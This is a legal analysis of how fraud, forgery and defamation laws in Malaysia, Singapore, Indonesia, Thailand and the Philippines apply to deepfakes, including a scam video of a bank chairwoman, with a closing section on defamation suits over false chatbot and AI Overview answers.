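Prosecutors must treat someone who only supplies a deepfake to a swindler as a helper. Under the penal codes derived from India's, a person who intentionally aids an offence abets it, and generally faces the same punishment as the main offender. It is harder to settle how much the supplier must know about the crime. In 1959 an English appeal court ruled on a man who had bought cutting equipment that burglars later used on a bank. The court held that he was guilty if he knew they intended that type of crime, even if he did not know which bank or which day, but that suspecting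 something illegal was not enough. Courts in Malaysia and Singapore may follow the ruling, though it does not bind them. Someone who sells a finished clip of a bank chairwoman promising returns of 30% a month would find it hard to deny knowing that it was meant for fraud. Someone who sells a voice-cloning program, or a moving likeness of her with no script, could deny it much more plausibly, because the buyer might use either for something else.

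Abetment by aid also requires a crime to aid. If the buyer never posts the video, the seller has not aided a crime, and the prosecutor has to look for a conspiracy between two people who may have exchanged only a few messages. Thai law also requires an offence, but it is slightly broader because a helper is liable even if the swindler did not know of the help, though for at most two-thirds of the sentence.

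Britain's Fraud Act, from which Singapore borrowed, closes this gap. Section 7 makes it a crime to make or supply an article, including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud, whether or not anyone uses it. Singapore's section 424A contains no equivalent offence. Malaysia has taken an approach similar to Britain's with people who supply bank accounts to scammers. In 2024 its lower house passed Penal Code amendments creating offences for "mule" accounts, which scammers borrow or buy to move money, as The Sun's *Dewan Rakyat passes amendments to Penal Code targeting online fraud* reported. Like a seller of fakes, an account holder may know very little about any particular scam. Malaysia's new cybercrime law will cover sellers of fakes who intend to facilitate a crime, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026). The Star's *Cybercrime Act to be enforced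 in early 2027, says Home Ministry* (2026) reports that the law is not yet in force.

Philippine prosecutors may be able to charge the seller as a principal. Computer-related identity theft, also in the 2012 Act, covers anyone who intentionally acquires, uses, transfers or possesses identifying information belonging to another, without right. The seller transfers the chairwoman's name and position along with her face. The Supreme Court upheld the offence in 2014 but read it narrowly, which gives him two lines of defence. The court required an illegitimate purpose, but selling to scammers supplies one. It also said that acquiring and spreading information that people have themselves made public is not theft, and the maker probably built his fake from speeches that the bank had posted. It is unclear whether that excuses him when he turns the speeches into something she never said. If the chairwoman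 is invented, the charge fails because the information belongs to nobody.

### When the victim gives up data

A caller who sounds like a company's chairwoman asks a customer for his password "to stop a fraud". He reads it out, then becomes suspicious and changes it before anyone logs in. He has lost no money, and a password is probably not property under Malaysian law.

The harm limb of section 415 still covers him, because he gave away his banking password, which he would not have done had he known the truth, and doing so is likely to harm him. The offence was complete when he read the password out, although it falls under section 417, with a maximum of five years, or under the personation section. Malaysian lawyers also take this limb seriously outside commerce. Malay Mail (2024) reported that a royal commission on Pulau Batu Puteh, an islet Malaysia had disputed with Singapore, cited it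 when suggesting a criminal investigation into a former prime minister. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Poh Yuan Nie v Public Prosecutor* (2022) concerned tutors convicted of cheating for feeding answers to candidates in a national examination, where the examiners had lost no property.

Article 147 of Indonesia's new criminal code counts data and computer programs as goods, along with electricity and money in a bank account, so a victim who hands over a password has handed over goods. Judges therefore do not have to decide whether data are goods, as Dutch judges had to decide for electricity in the dentist's case.

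In the Philippines, estafa (swindling) does not cover a customer who is tricked into giving a caller his password but changes it before the caller takes over his account, because his loss cannot be measured in money. The caller still commits identity theft by acquiring the customer's identifying information without right, though the penalty is lower because there was no damage. The Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 also punishes people who obtain sensitive identifying information by deception, but it does not apply here because it requires that they thereby gain control of the victim's account.

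Thailand has the widest gap. Section 341 requires property or a document of legal right, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that copying computer data was not theft because data is not a physical object. "Property" in the fraud section is broader than the term in the theft section, so the ruling does not settle whether data counts as property under Section 341. Thai prosecutors would do better to charge an attempt to obtain the customer's money, if they can prove the caller was after it, or to use the Computer Crime Act's ban on entering false data.

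The harm limb of section 415 may cover more than passwords. A clip might contain only the chairwoman's fake confession to theft, without the investment pitch. A customer believes it and forwards it to friends, which he would not have done had he known it was fake, and her reputation suffers. If the maker intended viewers to pass the clip on, he has met each element of cheating on the section's plain wording, even though nobody lost money. A court might well hesitate to accept that reading, because much defamation would then also be cheating.

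## When is a deepfake a forged document?

Forgery can apply earlier in a swindle than cheating. Cheating requires a victim who believes the lie, but a forger commits his crime as soon as he makes the false document with the required intention, even if he never shows it to anyone. That would help a prosecutor charge the man who makes and sells the bank chairwoman's video, since the cheating sections treat him as someone else's helper. But in countries that took their law from Britain, forgery covers only one kind of lie, and many deepfakes involve a different kind.

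### A document that lies about itself

At common law, a forged document must "tell a lie about itself", for example about who wrote it. A doctor who signs a sick note for a healthy friend has lied but has not committed forgery, because the note really is from the doctor. If the friend steals the notepad and writes the note in the doctor's name, he has made a false document, even if he is ill. In 1865 an English court refused to extradite a New York bank teller for forgery over false entries in his bank's books, because the books were what they appeared to be. India's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2009, on wording almost identical to Malaysia's, when it held that a man who sells land he does not own, but does so in his own name, has not made a false document.

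The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, notes that forgery depends on who issued the document under some national laws and on whether its contents are true under others. The Philippine Revised Penal Code, written in 1930, is closer to the second approach. Its list of ways to falsify a document includes making it appear that people took part in an act when they did not, which reads like a description of a deepfake. But the list applies only to documents, which Philippine courts have generally understood to be written.

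### Sections 463 and 464 in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore define forgery in two steps. Under section 464 (Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 464* gives the Singapore version), a person makes a false document if they dishonestly or fraudulently make a document, intending others to believe that it was made or authorised by someone who did not make or authorise it, or that it dates from a different time. Under section 463, this is forgery if the person does it with certain intentions, such as causing injury to any person or making someone part with property.

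English judges held in the 1850s that putting a painter's name on a copy of his picture was not forgery, because a painting was not a document. Singapore and Malaysia now define documents more broadly. Singapore's *Penal Code 1871* lists photographs, films and devices that store sounds as documents, and its forgery sections add the "electronic record", a term borrowed from the Electronic Transactions Act 2010. Section 29 of Malaysia's Penal Code covers recordings of still and moving images and of sound. A fake video file or a cloned voice message therefore qualifies in either country.

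A live deepfake call is less clearly a document. An electronic record in Singapore must be stored and retrievable, so a fake face on a video call that nobody records is probably not one. In a similar case in 1988, Britain's House of Lords held that two hackers who had logged in to a computer service with other people's passwords had not committed forgery, because the system kept the passwords only for a moment and so had not recorded or stored them. Malaysia's definition mentions transmission over a distance, so a prosecutor there could argue that it covers live calls.

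The element that causes the most trouble is the maker. A letter's apparent maker is the person who signs it, but a video is often unsigned. If the chairwoman's clip looks like a message she filmed on her own phone, or carries the bank's logo, viewers will assume that she or the bank made or authorised it. People likewise take a voice message to come from the speaker. In one of the section's illustrations, a man writes a letter praising his own character and signs it with another person's name to get a job. A fake endorsement from a chairwoman is similar.

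Suppose, though, that her confession looks like footage a waiter secretly shot in a restaurant. Nobody who watches it thinks she made it or agreed to it. The apparent maker is an anonymous waiter, and the falsehood is about what happened at the table. The defence would compare it to the doctor's dishonest sick note. A prosecutor could reply that the clip is also false about its own origin, because it appears to come from a camera but was made with software. But section 464 covers who made the document and when, and does not mention how. On that wording the defence has the better argument, unless the clip carries a false date, which would fall under the part of the section about time.

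How the man made the clip may also matter. Many deepfakes are genuine footage in which software has changed the lips and the sound. Section 464 separately covers anyone who, without authority, dishonestly or fraudulently alters a material part of a document or record, and under that provision the prosecutor need not show whom viewers took to be the maker. The defence could argue that the bank's original is intact and that the accused changed only his own copy. If a court rejects that argument, editing a real speech would be forgery even though generating an identical clip from nothing might not be.

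Under section 464 of Malaysia's Penal Code, a person can make a false document without altering an original. The friend in the sick-note example made one from a blank stolen notepad, and a man who has software produce a certificate in a real doctor's name also makes one. The Penang Institute is therefore largely mistaken in its concern that the forgery sections may not cover a medical certificate or degree transcript made entirely by AI because the forger has not altered an original.

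Section 463 covers a broad range of intentions. Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 463* includes intent "that fraud may be committed", which need not be the maker's own fraud. If the chairwoman's video passes as hers, a man who makes it for a swindler to use is a forger, even if the swindler never posts it. The forger need not be after money either, because "injury" in both codes includes harm to reputation. Section 469 specifically covers forgery meant to harm someone's reputation, and Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 469* gives a maximum of five years in Singapore. The basic offence carries up to four years there and forgery for the purpose of cheating up to ten, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man to be charged with forgery* (2023). The Malaysian maximums are lower, at two years for the basic offence, three for harming a reputation and seven for cheating.

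### Data that people act on "for legal purposes"

Article 7 of the Budapest Convention covers computer-related forgery. It requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and without right inputs, alters, deletes or suppresses computer data, producing inauthentic data, intending that people consider it or act on it "for legal purposes" as if it were authentic. A state may also require an intent to defraud.

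The drafters wanted an offence parallel to the forgery of paper documents, because some older laws covered only statements readable with the naked eye. According to the Council of Europe's report, the data must be equivalent to a public or private document that has legal effects. The offence must cover deception about who issued the data, and states may extend it to deception about whether the data is genuine. "Legal purposes" includes legal transactions.

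A fake face in a bank's identity check fits forgery law well, since the bank relies on the image to decide whom it is contracting with. So does a cloned voice message in which a chairwoman orders her finance department to pay a supplier, or a doctored recording submitted to a court. The ordinary investment advertisement with a fake celebrity endorsement is a borderline case. A viewer who invests enters a contract, so the prosecutor can argue that he acted on the video in a legal transaction. The defence can answer that a celebrity's praise creates no right or duty, and so has no legal effect. The prosecutor has almost no argument that a fake confession posted to embarrass someone is a forged document, and the argument is weaker still for an intimate deepfake.

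The Philippines, which joined the convention in 2018, copied most of Article 7, including its legal-purpose requirement, into section 4(b)(1) of the Cybercrime Prevention Act (Republic Act 10175). The maximum prison term is twelve years. A second offence covers people who knowingly use the forged data to further a fraudulent or dishonest scheme, including a swindler who bought the fake from someone else. But it applies only to data produced by computer-related forgery as the Act defines it, so the legal-purpose requirement still has to be met. The forgery offence in Malaysia's new cybercrime law will also require a legal purpose, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners.

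### Indonesia's Article 35

Indonesia's offence has no legal-purpose requirement. Article 35 of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law) punishes anyone who deliberately, and without right or unlawfully, manipulates, creates, changes, removes or damages electronic information or an electronic document with the aim that people regard it as authentic data. Article 51(1) sets the maximum penalty at twelve years in prison, a fine of Rp12 billion, or both. The Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) reproduces both articles in its March ruling, *Putusan Nomor 50/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026).

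Article 35 dates from 2008, and the 2024 amendment, which rewrote the ITE Law's provisions on defamation and hatred, did not change it. When the new criminal code took effect, a companion statute, Republik Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Nomor 1 Tahun 2026 tentang Penyesuaian Pidana* (2026), repealed several ITE Law articles but not Articles 35 and 51(1), so the prison term stands. The maximum fine falls to Rp5 billion, because the statute replaces the old fines for offences that carry between eleven and fifteen years with one of the code's fixed categories. The statute did repeal Article 36, which punished several other computer offences more heavily when they caused somebody a loss.

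Indonesia's ordinary forgery offence, Article 391 of the new code, is much narrower than Article 35. It covers only documents that can create a right, an obligation or a release from debt, or that serve as evidence of something, and use of the document must be capable of causing loss. Article 35 has neither requirement, and its maximum sentence is twelve years rather than six.

How Article 35 applies therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "authentic" data, and the ITE Law does not define "authentic". A judge could read the word as forgery lawyers would, to mean that the data comes from its apparent source. The judge could also read it to mean a true recording of something that happened, in which case Article 35 would cover the waiter's footage of the confession without any need to argue about who made it.

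It is also unclear whether the maker must intend people to believe the fake or only intend it to look realistic. The first reading fits the men whom police accused of using fake videos of President Prabowo Subianto to collect money. The article probably covers the student whom police arrested in 2025 over an AI-made meme of Mr Prabowo kissing his predecessor only under the second reading. The first is better because the stated aim is the only element that separates a swindler from a cartoonist, and a court that accepted realism instead would largely remove that element.

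Article 35 can be used against people who make no fakes. The former minister Roy Suryo and two others who wrote a book disputing former president Joko Widodo's university diploma told the Constitutional Court that Jakarta police had named them as suspects under several provisions, including Article 35, before the book was finished. They described their work as digital forensics and asked the court to exempt anyone who reconstructs, simulates, marks or tests electronic data for research, in good faith and in the public interest. The court dismissed the petition as unclear, partly because its requests did not match its reasons and partly because it combined several articles in an unusual way. The judges did not consider whether Article 35 is too broad, so that question is still open.

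### Thailand's section 14

Thailand's Computer Crime Act avoids the question of who counts as a deepfake's maker because it covers both forged and false data. Section 14(1), as amended in 2017, punishes anyone who dishonestly or deceptively enters distorted, forged or false data into a computer system in a way likely to damage the public. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If the offender acts against a particular person and not the public, the maximum is three years and the parties can settle the case.

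The 2017 amendment also excluded criminal defamation, because complainants had been using the section to add a computer charge to ordinary disputes about reputation. The chairwoman's fake confession therefore falls mainly under defamation law, or under section 16 of the same Act, which covers edited pictures that expose someone to contempt. But section 14(2) punishes false data likely to harm the country's economic security or cause public panic, and it does not require dishonesty. It would be the more natural charge if she appeared to confess to emptying the bank and depositors might rush to withdraw their money.

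### The chairwoman's video under each provision

| Provision | Object | Falsity | Purpose | Harm | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Penal Code ss 463–465 | Document, including video and sound recordings | False maker, authority or date, or a material alteration | Dishonest or fraudulent, with an intent listed in s 463 | Need not occur | 2 years (3 for harming a reputation, 7 for cheating) |
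| Singapore, Penal Code ss 463–465 | Document or electronic record | As in Malaysia | As in Malaysia | Need not occur | 4 years (5 for harming a reputation, 10 for cheating) |
| Budapest Convention art 7 | Computer data | Inauthentic, at least about the issuer | That people treat it as authentic for legal purposes; states may add intent to defraud | None | Left to each state |
| Philippines, RA 10175 s 4(b)(1) | Computer data | Inauthentic | That people treat it as authentic for legal purposes | None | 12 years |
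| Indonesia, ITE Law art 35 | Electronic information or document | Manipulated, created or changed | That people regard it as authentic | None | 12 years |
| Thailand, Computer Crime Act s 14(1) | Computer data | Distorted, forged or false | Dishonest or deceptive | Likely damage to the public | 5 years (3 if against a particular person) |

If the video only recommends the investment scheme, Indonesian and Thai prosecutors have a straightforward forgery case. In Malaysia and Singapore, the charge can succeed if the clip passes as her own message or the bank's. In the Philippines, it depends on whether praise for an investment counts as something people act on for legal purposes, so estafa remains the safer charge.

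A satirist who labels her clip clearly is safe under all of these provisions, at least on their wording, since she does not want anyone to believe it. But suppose a comedian posts the confession without a label and reveals the next day that it was a stunt about bank charges. She meant to deceive people briefly and gained nothing. In Malaysia and Singapore, she could argue that she acted neither dishonestly nor fraudulently, though a prosecutor might answer that she meant to injure the chairwoman's reputation. In the Philippines, she did not intend the clip for any legal purpose. In Indonesia, she did want people to regard the clip as authentic, and the maximum sentence is the same as for someone who used it to steal. Her best defence there is that she did not act "without right", because the constitution protects expression, but a judge would decide how far that helps her.

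In Malaysia and Singapore, making a deepfake video with intent to defraud or injure is enough for forgery, even if nobody has seen it. A swindler caught with the video on his laptop before posting it could therefore be liable, while a hobbyist who made it to try out some software would not be. Indonesia's Article 35 also covers creating data, but someone who never meant to show the clip to anyone can hardly have intended people to regard it as authentic. In Thailand, a file that stays on a laptop probably falls outside the offence because it is unlikely to damage the public.

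Forgery law treats a deepfake of an invented chairwoman much like one of a real person. Under an explanation in section 464, a document in the name of a fictitious person may be a forgery if the maker wants people to think a real person made it. The Indonesian and Thai provisions do not require an identifiable victim. The Philippine identity theft offence does not cover an invented person, but a generated face that passes a bank's identity check is still inauthentic data that the bank acts on for a legal purpose.

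The schoolboy who shares a fake nude of a classmate is harder to charge with any of these offences, because nobody thinks she made or authorised the picture and it has no legal purpose. If he tells his friends it is fake, even Article 35 does not apply unless a court accepts that a realistic picture is enough. Under that reading, the cartoonist could also face twelve years in prison.

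## Can a deepfake, or a chatbot's false answer, be defamation?

A deepfake of a real person is defamatory if it would make ordinary viewers think worse of her. Defamation is therefore the natural claim over the bank chairwoman's fake confession. Forgery law is hard to apply if the video looks like footage that a waiter shot in secret, but defamation depends on what viewers would believe about her, whoever seems to have filmed it. Abbas and colleagues note that many countries still deal with false information through broad offences such as defamation. Defamation is harder to apply to fakes that nobody believes, fakes that flatter and fakes of the dead, and harder still when an AI system produces the falsehood and nobody meant to tell a lie.

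### What a claimant has to prove

Civil defamation law in Malaysia and Singapore comes from English common law. The claimant must prove that the defendant made a defamatory statement, that it referred to her, and that he published it to at least one other person. The court then presumes that the statement is false and, if it is in a permanent form such as a video, that it harmed her. The defendant must prove any defence.

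A defamatory statement need not be in words. The Indian Penal Code illustrates criminal defamation with a man who is asked who stole a watch and answers by drawing Z running away with it. Malaysia and Singapore kept this example in their own penal codes. An AI-generated video of a chairwoman emptying a safe is the same kind of statement.

Publication means communicating the statement to anyone other than the person defamed, so a message to one friend is enough. Someone who makes a deepfake video and keeps it on his laptop has not published it, nor has a blackmailer who sends it only to the chairwoman it depicts. Anyone who reposts the video publishes it again and can be sued for that, even if he thought it was genuine.

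The chairwoman's face is enough to show that the video refers to her. If she were invented, a real woman who resembled her might try to sue. In 1910 Britain's House of Lords upheld an award to the barrister Artemus Jones after a newspaper gave his name to a churchwarden it believed it had invented. In 2001 an English judge refused to extend that ruling to a woman who looked like the model in an advertisement for a pornographic website, because doing so would burden free expression too heavily. A generated face that accidentally resembles a real banker's is closer to the 2001 case than to the 1910 one.

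The Jones case also shows how little fault matters in a civil claim, since the newspaper had never heard of the barrister and still had to pay damages. Malaysia and Singapore have since allowed innocent publishers to avoid liability if they promptly offer a correction and an apology, but a claimant still does not have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false.

The usual defences are truth, fair comment and privilege, which protects some statements made in court, in parliament or under a duty. They help the maker of a realistic fake very little. If a deepfake shows a chairwoman confessing to theft, its maker might prove that she stole, but he would have trouble proving that she confessed on camera. Fair comment protects opinions based on true facts, but a convincing deepfake presents an invented fact.

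A successful claimant gets damages and usually an injunction, but a defamation suit is slow. In Singapore she can also apply under the Protection from Harassment Act 2014 for an order to stop publication or to post a correction. *Deepfakes in Singapore* (2026), by the law firm Withers, reports that the court sometimes issues such orders within 48 hours. Companies can apply too, so the bank can act without waiting for its chairwoman.

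### Defamation as a crime

The criminal offences cover much the same conduct but require some guilty state of mind. What they require varies, as do the maximum sentences.

| Offence | State of mind | When truth excuses | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Singapore, Penal Code ss 499–500 | Intends, knows or has reason to believe that the statement will harm reputation | If publication is for the public good | 2 years |
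| Thailand, Criminal Code ss 326 and 328 | Intends to make the allegation to a third person | Unless it concerns a private matter of no public benefit | 1 year, or 2 if published by means such as pictures or recordings |
| Indonesia, ITE Law art 27A | Deliberately attacks someone's honour by accusing them of something, so that the public will know | If the accused acted in the public interest or in self-defence | 2 years, or 4 for a knowing falsehood |
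| Philippines, RA 10175 s 4(c)(4) (cyberlibel) | Malice, which the court normally presumes | If published with good motives and for justifiable ends | 8 years |

The swindler who posts the fake confession satisfies all of them. The comedian who leaves her stunt unlabelled for a day probably does too. She was neither dishonest nor fraudulent, but that does not help her in Malaysia, because section 499 requires only that she had reason to believe the clip would harm the chairwoman's reputation, and a confession to theft plainly would.

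Indonesia's offence is narrower in who can be a victim. Its Constitutional Court ruled in April 2025 that the victim under Article 27A must be an individual, not a government body or company, so the chairwoman could complain about the video but her bank could not. In Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines, a company can also be the victim. The Indonesian court also ruled that the accusation must be of an act that lowers the person's honour or good name. Indonesia's new criminal code has its own defamation offences, with heavier penalties if the offender used information technology, and a prosecutor dealing with a video posted since January 2026 would look there first.

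Philippine law has the harshest sentences because cyberlibel carries a penalty one degree higher than ordinary libel. The Supreme Court softened the law in 2014 by limiting liability to the original author of a post and excluding people who merely react to it. Someone who makes and posts a deepfake is an original author. Someone who only shares it has a good defence in the Philippines, though the same defence would be poor in a Malaysian civil court.

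For a victim, the main advantage of a criminal complaint is that the police can try to identify the person behind an anonymous account at no cost to her. A politician could use a complaint in the same way to identify someone who posted a cartoon he dislikes.

### Section 16 of Thailand's Computer Crime Act

Thailand has punished damaging faked pictures since 2007. Section 16 of its *Computer-Related Crime Act* (2007) covers anyone who puts into a computer system a picture of another person that has been created, edited or altered, electronically or by any other means, in a way likely to bring that person into disrepute, hatred or humiliation. In the digital ministry's translation of the current Act, the penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 200,000 baht. In the older text held by the Cyber Policy Portal, the fine was 60,000 baht and the court could choose between prison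 and a fine.

Unlike in ordinary defamation, a prosecutor using section 16 does not have to show that the picture accuses its subject of anything or that anyone would believe it, because humiliation is enough. A fake nude that a whole school knows to be fake is outside cheating, mostly outside forgery and doubtfully within defamation, but section 16 clearly covers it. Thai legislators did not have to amend the section when image generators arrived, since it already covered pictures "created" by any means.

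Thailand's *Commission of Computer-Related Offences Act (No. 2)* (2017) confines the offence to systems that the public can access. This limit appears in the Thai original and in the translation made for the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, but not in the ministry's translation. A schoolboy who sends the picture to three friends in a closed chat may therefore escape liability, unlike one who posts it on an open page. The section covers only pictures of "another person", which excludes a picture of an invented woman. A cloned voice on its own is also excluded, so the Criminal Code applies to it instead.

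The section covers pictures of people who have died if the picture is likely to bring disgrace on their parents, spouse or children, who can complain. The victim and the accused can settle the case. On conviction, the court may order the picture destroyed and make the offender pay to publicise the judgment. Anyone who then knowingly keeps a copy faces half the penalty. Defamation law elsewhere in the region rarely gives courts such direct power over copies held by other people.

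The law puts satire at risk, because a caricature is an altered picture meant to embarrass, even if it is labelled. The accused must rely on an exception for good-faith posts that make ordinary fair comment, and judges have wide discretion over what qualifies. When the amendment was still a bill, Amnesty International Thailand warned that anyone making a meme of an official risked three years in prison. It also warned that merely possessing such a picture would be a crime. The second warning overstates the Act as passed, which requires people to destroy copies only after a court order.

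Thai officials have already applied section 16 to AI. The Nation Thailand's *Anti-Fake News Centre warns AI deepfake images breach Thai law* reported a government warning in 2026 to people who use AI to give others exaggerated facial expressions. The warning listed section 16, criminal defamation (including by fabricated voice) and the offence of entering false data. The false-data offence is a doubtful fit, because someone who makes a friend's face cry for a joke has probably not acted dishonestly or deceptively. A 2017 amendment stopped complainants from adding section 14(1) to defamation cases, but they can still use section 16.

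### Fakes with a label

Outside Thailand, a clear label is usually a good defence. The best authority is a 1995 House of Lords decision about images very like deepfakes. In the early 1990s a British newspaper printed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the nearly naked bodies of people in pornographic poses. The captions and text explained that the pictures came from a computer game that had used the actors' faces without their knowledge. The House of Lords rejected the actors' claim because a publication has to be read as a whole, and no ordinary person who read the article could think that the actors had posed. The judges accepted that some readers would look only at the pictures and the headline, but held that this made no difference.

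Courts in Malaysia and Singapore would take that ruling seriously. It protects the satirist who labels her clip of the chairwoman, provided the label is as noticeable as the clip. It gives less protection to someone who puts "parody" far down in a caption, where the platform hides it. It does not protect a stranger who cuts out the label and reposts the rest, since he is publishing a new statement without the explanation. The satirist's liability for the stranger's version depends largely on whether she should have expected it.

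### Sexual images that nobody believes

The same ruling weakens the schoolgirl's claim. If all her classmates know that the picture is fake, they learn nothing about her from it, so on the reasoning in the *Neighbours* case it has not lowered their opinion of her. She could argue that defamation also covers ridicule. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal allowed an actor to sue over reviews that called him hideously ugly, although they did not accuse him of wrongdoing. Her argument is respectable, but the court would have to treat humiliation as loss of reputation, and the judges in the actor's case were divided. Indonesia's offence fits no better, because a picture that everybody knows is fake does not accuse her of doing anything.

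Japan tried defamation law on sexual deepfakes earlier than most countries. In October 2020 the Tokyo police arrested two men accused of putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos, on suspicion of defaming the actresses and infringing the copyright in the original films. The Japanese offence covers anyone who harms a person's reputation by publicly alleging facts, true or false, and carries up to three years in prison. In this case, the alleged fact was that the actresses had performed in pornography. That argument works if viewers might think the video is real, but it is much weaker when a website advertises its videos as deepfakes, as many do to attract customers. Prosecutors also need a complaint from the victim, who may not want to draw attention to the video.

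The Japanese police have since relied on obscenity law as well. In October 2025 they arrested a man accused of using generative AI to make sexual images of famous women and displaying them online. An obscenity charge requires neither a complaint nor a viewer who was fooled. But obscenity law exists to protect public morals, and it does not cover images that are degrading but not explicit enough to be obscene. At the end of 2025 Japan still had no national offence written for sexual deepfakes of adults. Singapore and Malaysia, among others, have moved towards offences based on consent, under which it does not matter whether viewers were fooled.

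### Flattering fakes

In the chairwoman's other clip, which contains only the investment pitch, she comes across as helpful and well informed. Praising a product does not obviously harm the person who seems to praise it, but a statement can be defamatory because of what it implies. In 1931 the House of Lords allowed Cyril Tolley, an amateur golfer, to sue a chocolate company that had drawn him in an advertisement with its chocolate in his pocket, because people who knew the rules of amateur sport might think he had taken money for it.

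A banker who seems to promote a scheme promising 30% a month has a stronger case than Tolley, because viewers may conclude that she is reckless or involved in the fraud. But viewers who believe the pitch will think well of her, at least until they lose their money, and those who recognise the scam may also recognise that the video is fake. She needs viewers who recognise the scam but think the video is real. There are probably many of them, though the video's maker could dispute that.

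Other civil claims avoid the question of reputation. Withers suggests passing off, which protects the goodwill of a business against false association, and malicious falsehood, which requires malice and financial loss. The English courts applied passing off to a doctored photograph in 2002. The racing driver Eddie Irvine sued a radio station that had replaced the mobile phone in his hand with a radio bearing its name, and he won because the picture damaged his trade in endorsements. A bank chairwoman may have no such trade, so her bank would be the better claimant.

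### The dead

At common law nobody can sue for defaming the dead, and relatives can sue only if the statement also defames them. Nobody could therefore bring a civil defamation claim on Lee Kuan Yew's behalf over the synthetic video of him.

The criminal codes go further and cover some statements about the dead. Under an explanation to section 499, such a statement can be defamation if it would have harmed the person when alive and was intended to hurt the family's feelings. The Philippine definition of libel includes blackening the memory of the dead. Indonesia's new code also makes defaming the dead an offence, and Thailand's Criminal Code does so where the allegation is likely to damage the reputation of close relatives. Most of these provisions are badly suited to political fakes. Someone who fakes a late prime minister's endorsement of a party wants votes rather than to hurt the family,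 and the endorsement may not be discreditable.

### When the AI system produces the falsehood

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a bank's chairwoman is honest, and it falsely replies that she has admitted stealing from the bank. The statement would be defamatory in a newspaper. But lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, has published it here, because no person wrote it or knew about it until the customer read it.

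The best-known ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. Tedone (2026) describes the facts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. After several failed attempts, he got an invented summary linking Mark Walters, a radio host, to embezzlement. Walters sued, and the judge found for OpenAI without a trial.

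She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as stating actual facts. The text concerned a lawsuit filed after the period covered by ChatGPT's training data, and Riehl had received repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that the program made things up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. He had worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, the judge found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters, as a public figure, had to prove that OpenAI knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it, and he could not prove even negligence. Third, he had no damages to recover. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats the Charge* reports that he conceded he had suffered no actual loss and had never asked for a correction.

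The case is only limited support for the claim that a disclaimer protects an AI company, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The warnings counted because of who read them and what he already knew. The judge was not dealing with a customer who believed the answer and closed her account. Tedone doubts that courts will give disclaimers as much weight once people trust AI more. That seems right, and it is awkward for a company to tell judges that nobody should believe a product it sells as reliable.

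Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has much better facts. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes former customers who said they had cancelled after reading in their search results that the company had settled a case with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, though there had been no such case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) cites one lost contract worth $150,000 and a letter putting the losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Wolf River also does not seem to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove that Google knew of the error or was reckless.

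No court appears to have ruled on Google's liability to Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court, and on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in another American case, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit over Google's Bard chatbot, which had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault. Judges do not decide at that stage whether the allegations are true. Starbuck's evidence that Google deliberately biased the model against him includes the chatbot's own output saying so, which the judge declined to reject before the parties had exchanged evidence. That output seems unlikely to last as evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal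 record can just as easily invent a confession by its maker.

A chatbot can also confuse two people. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, one of the American cases listed in *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), Microsoft's Bing combined the lives of Jeffery Battle, a businessman, and a man with almost the same name who had been convicted of a terrorism offence. Each half of the answer was roughly true of one of the two men. The case went to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use, so it produced no ruling on defamation.

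### What the Munich court held

The strongest ruling against an AI company comes from Germany, where on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I barred Google from repeating false statements that its AI Overviews had made about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). A search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced an answer beginning "Yes", followed by claims that the business lured customers into subscriptions and kept changing its name. The system had confused the publisher with unconnected firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

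German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to the content it links to, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is different because it is Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and made claims that were in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. The protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content did not apply.

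The court was also worried that nobody would be answerable for a falsehood that took some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false statements, and Google would not be liable if it had to act only on obvious violations. Google could check for such falsehoods by comparing its summary with the pages it was based on.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers and can follow the links. The court replied that a reader's ability to check a statement does not excuse the person who made it. German press law protects people against the impression left on readers who see only the front page, and the court applied the same rule to an overview that was complete in itself and carried no warning of unreliability. This is nearly the opposite of the *Neighbours* ruling, in which the Lords expected readers to go on to the text. A lawyer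 for an AI company in Singapore would cite the English case, and the victim's lawyer would answer that the newspaper printed the explanation on the same page as the pictures.

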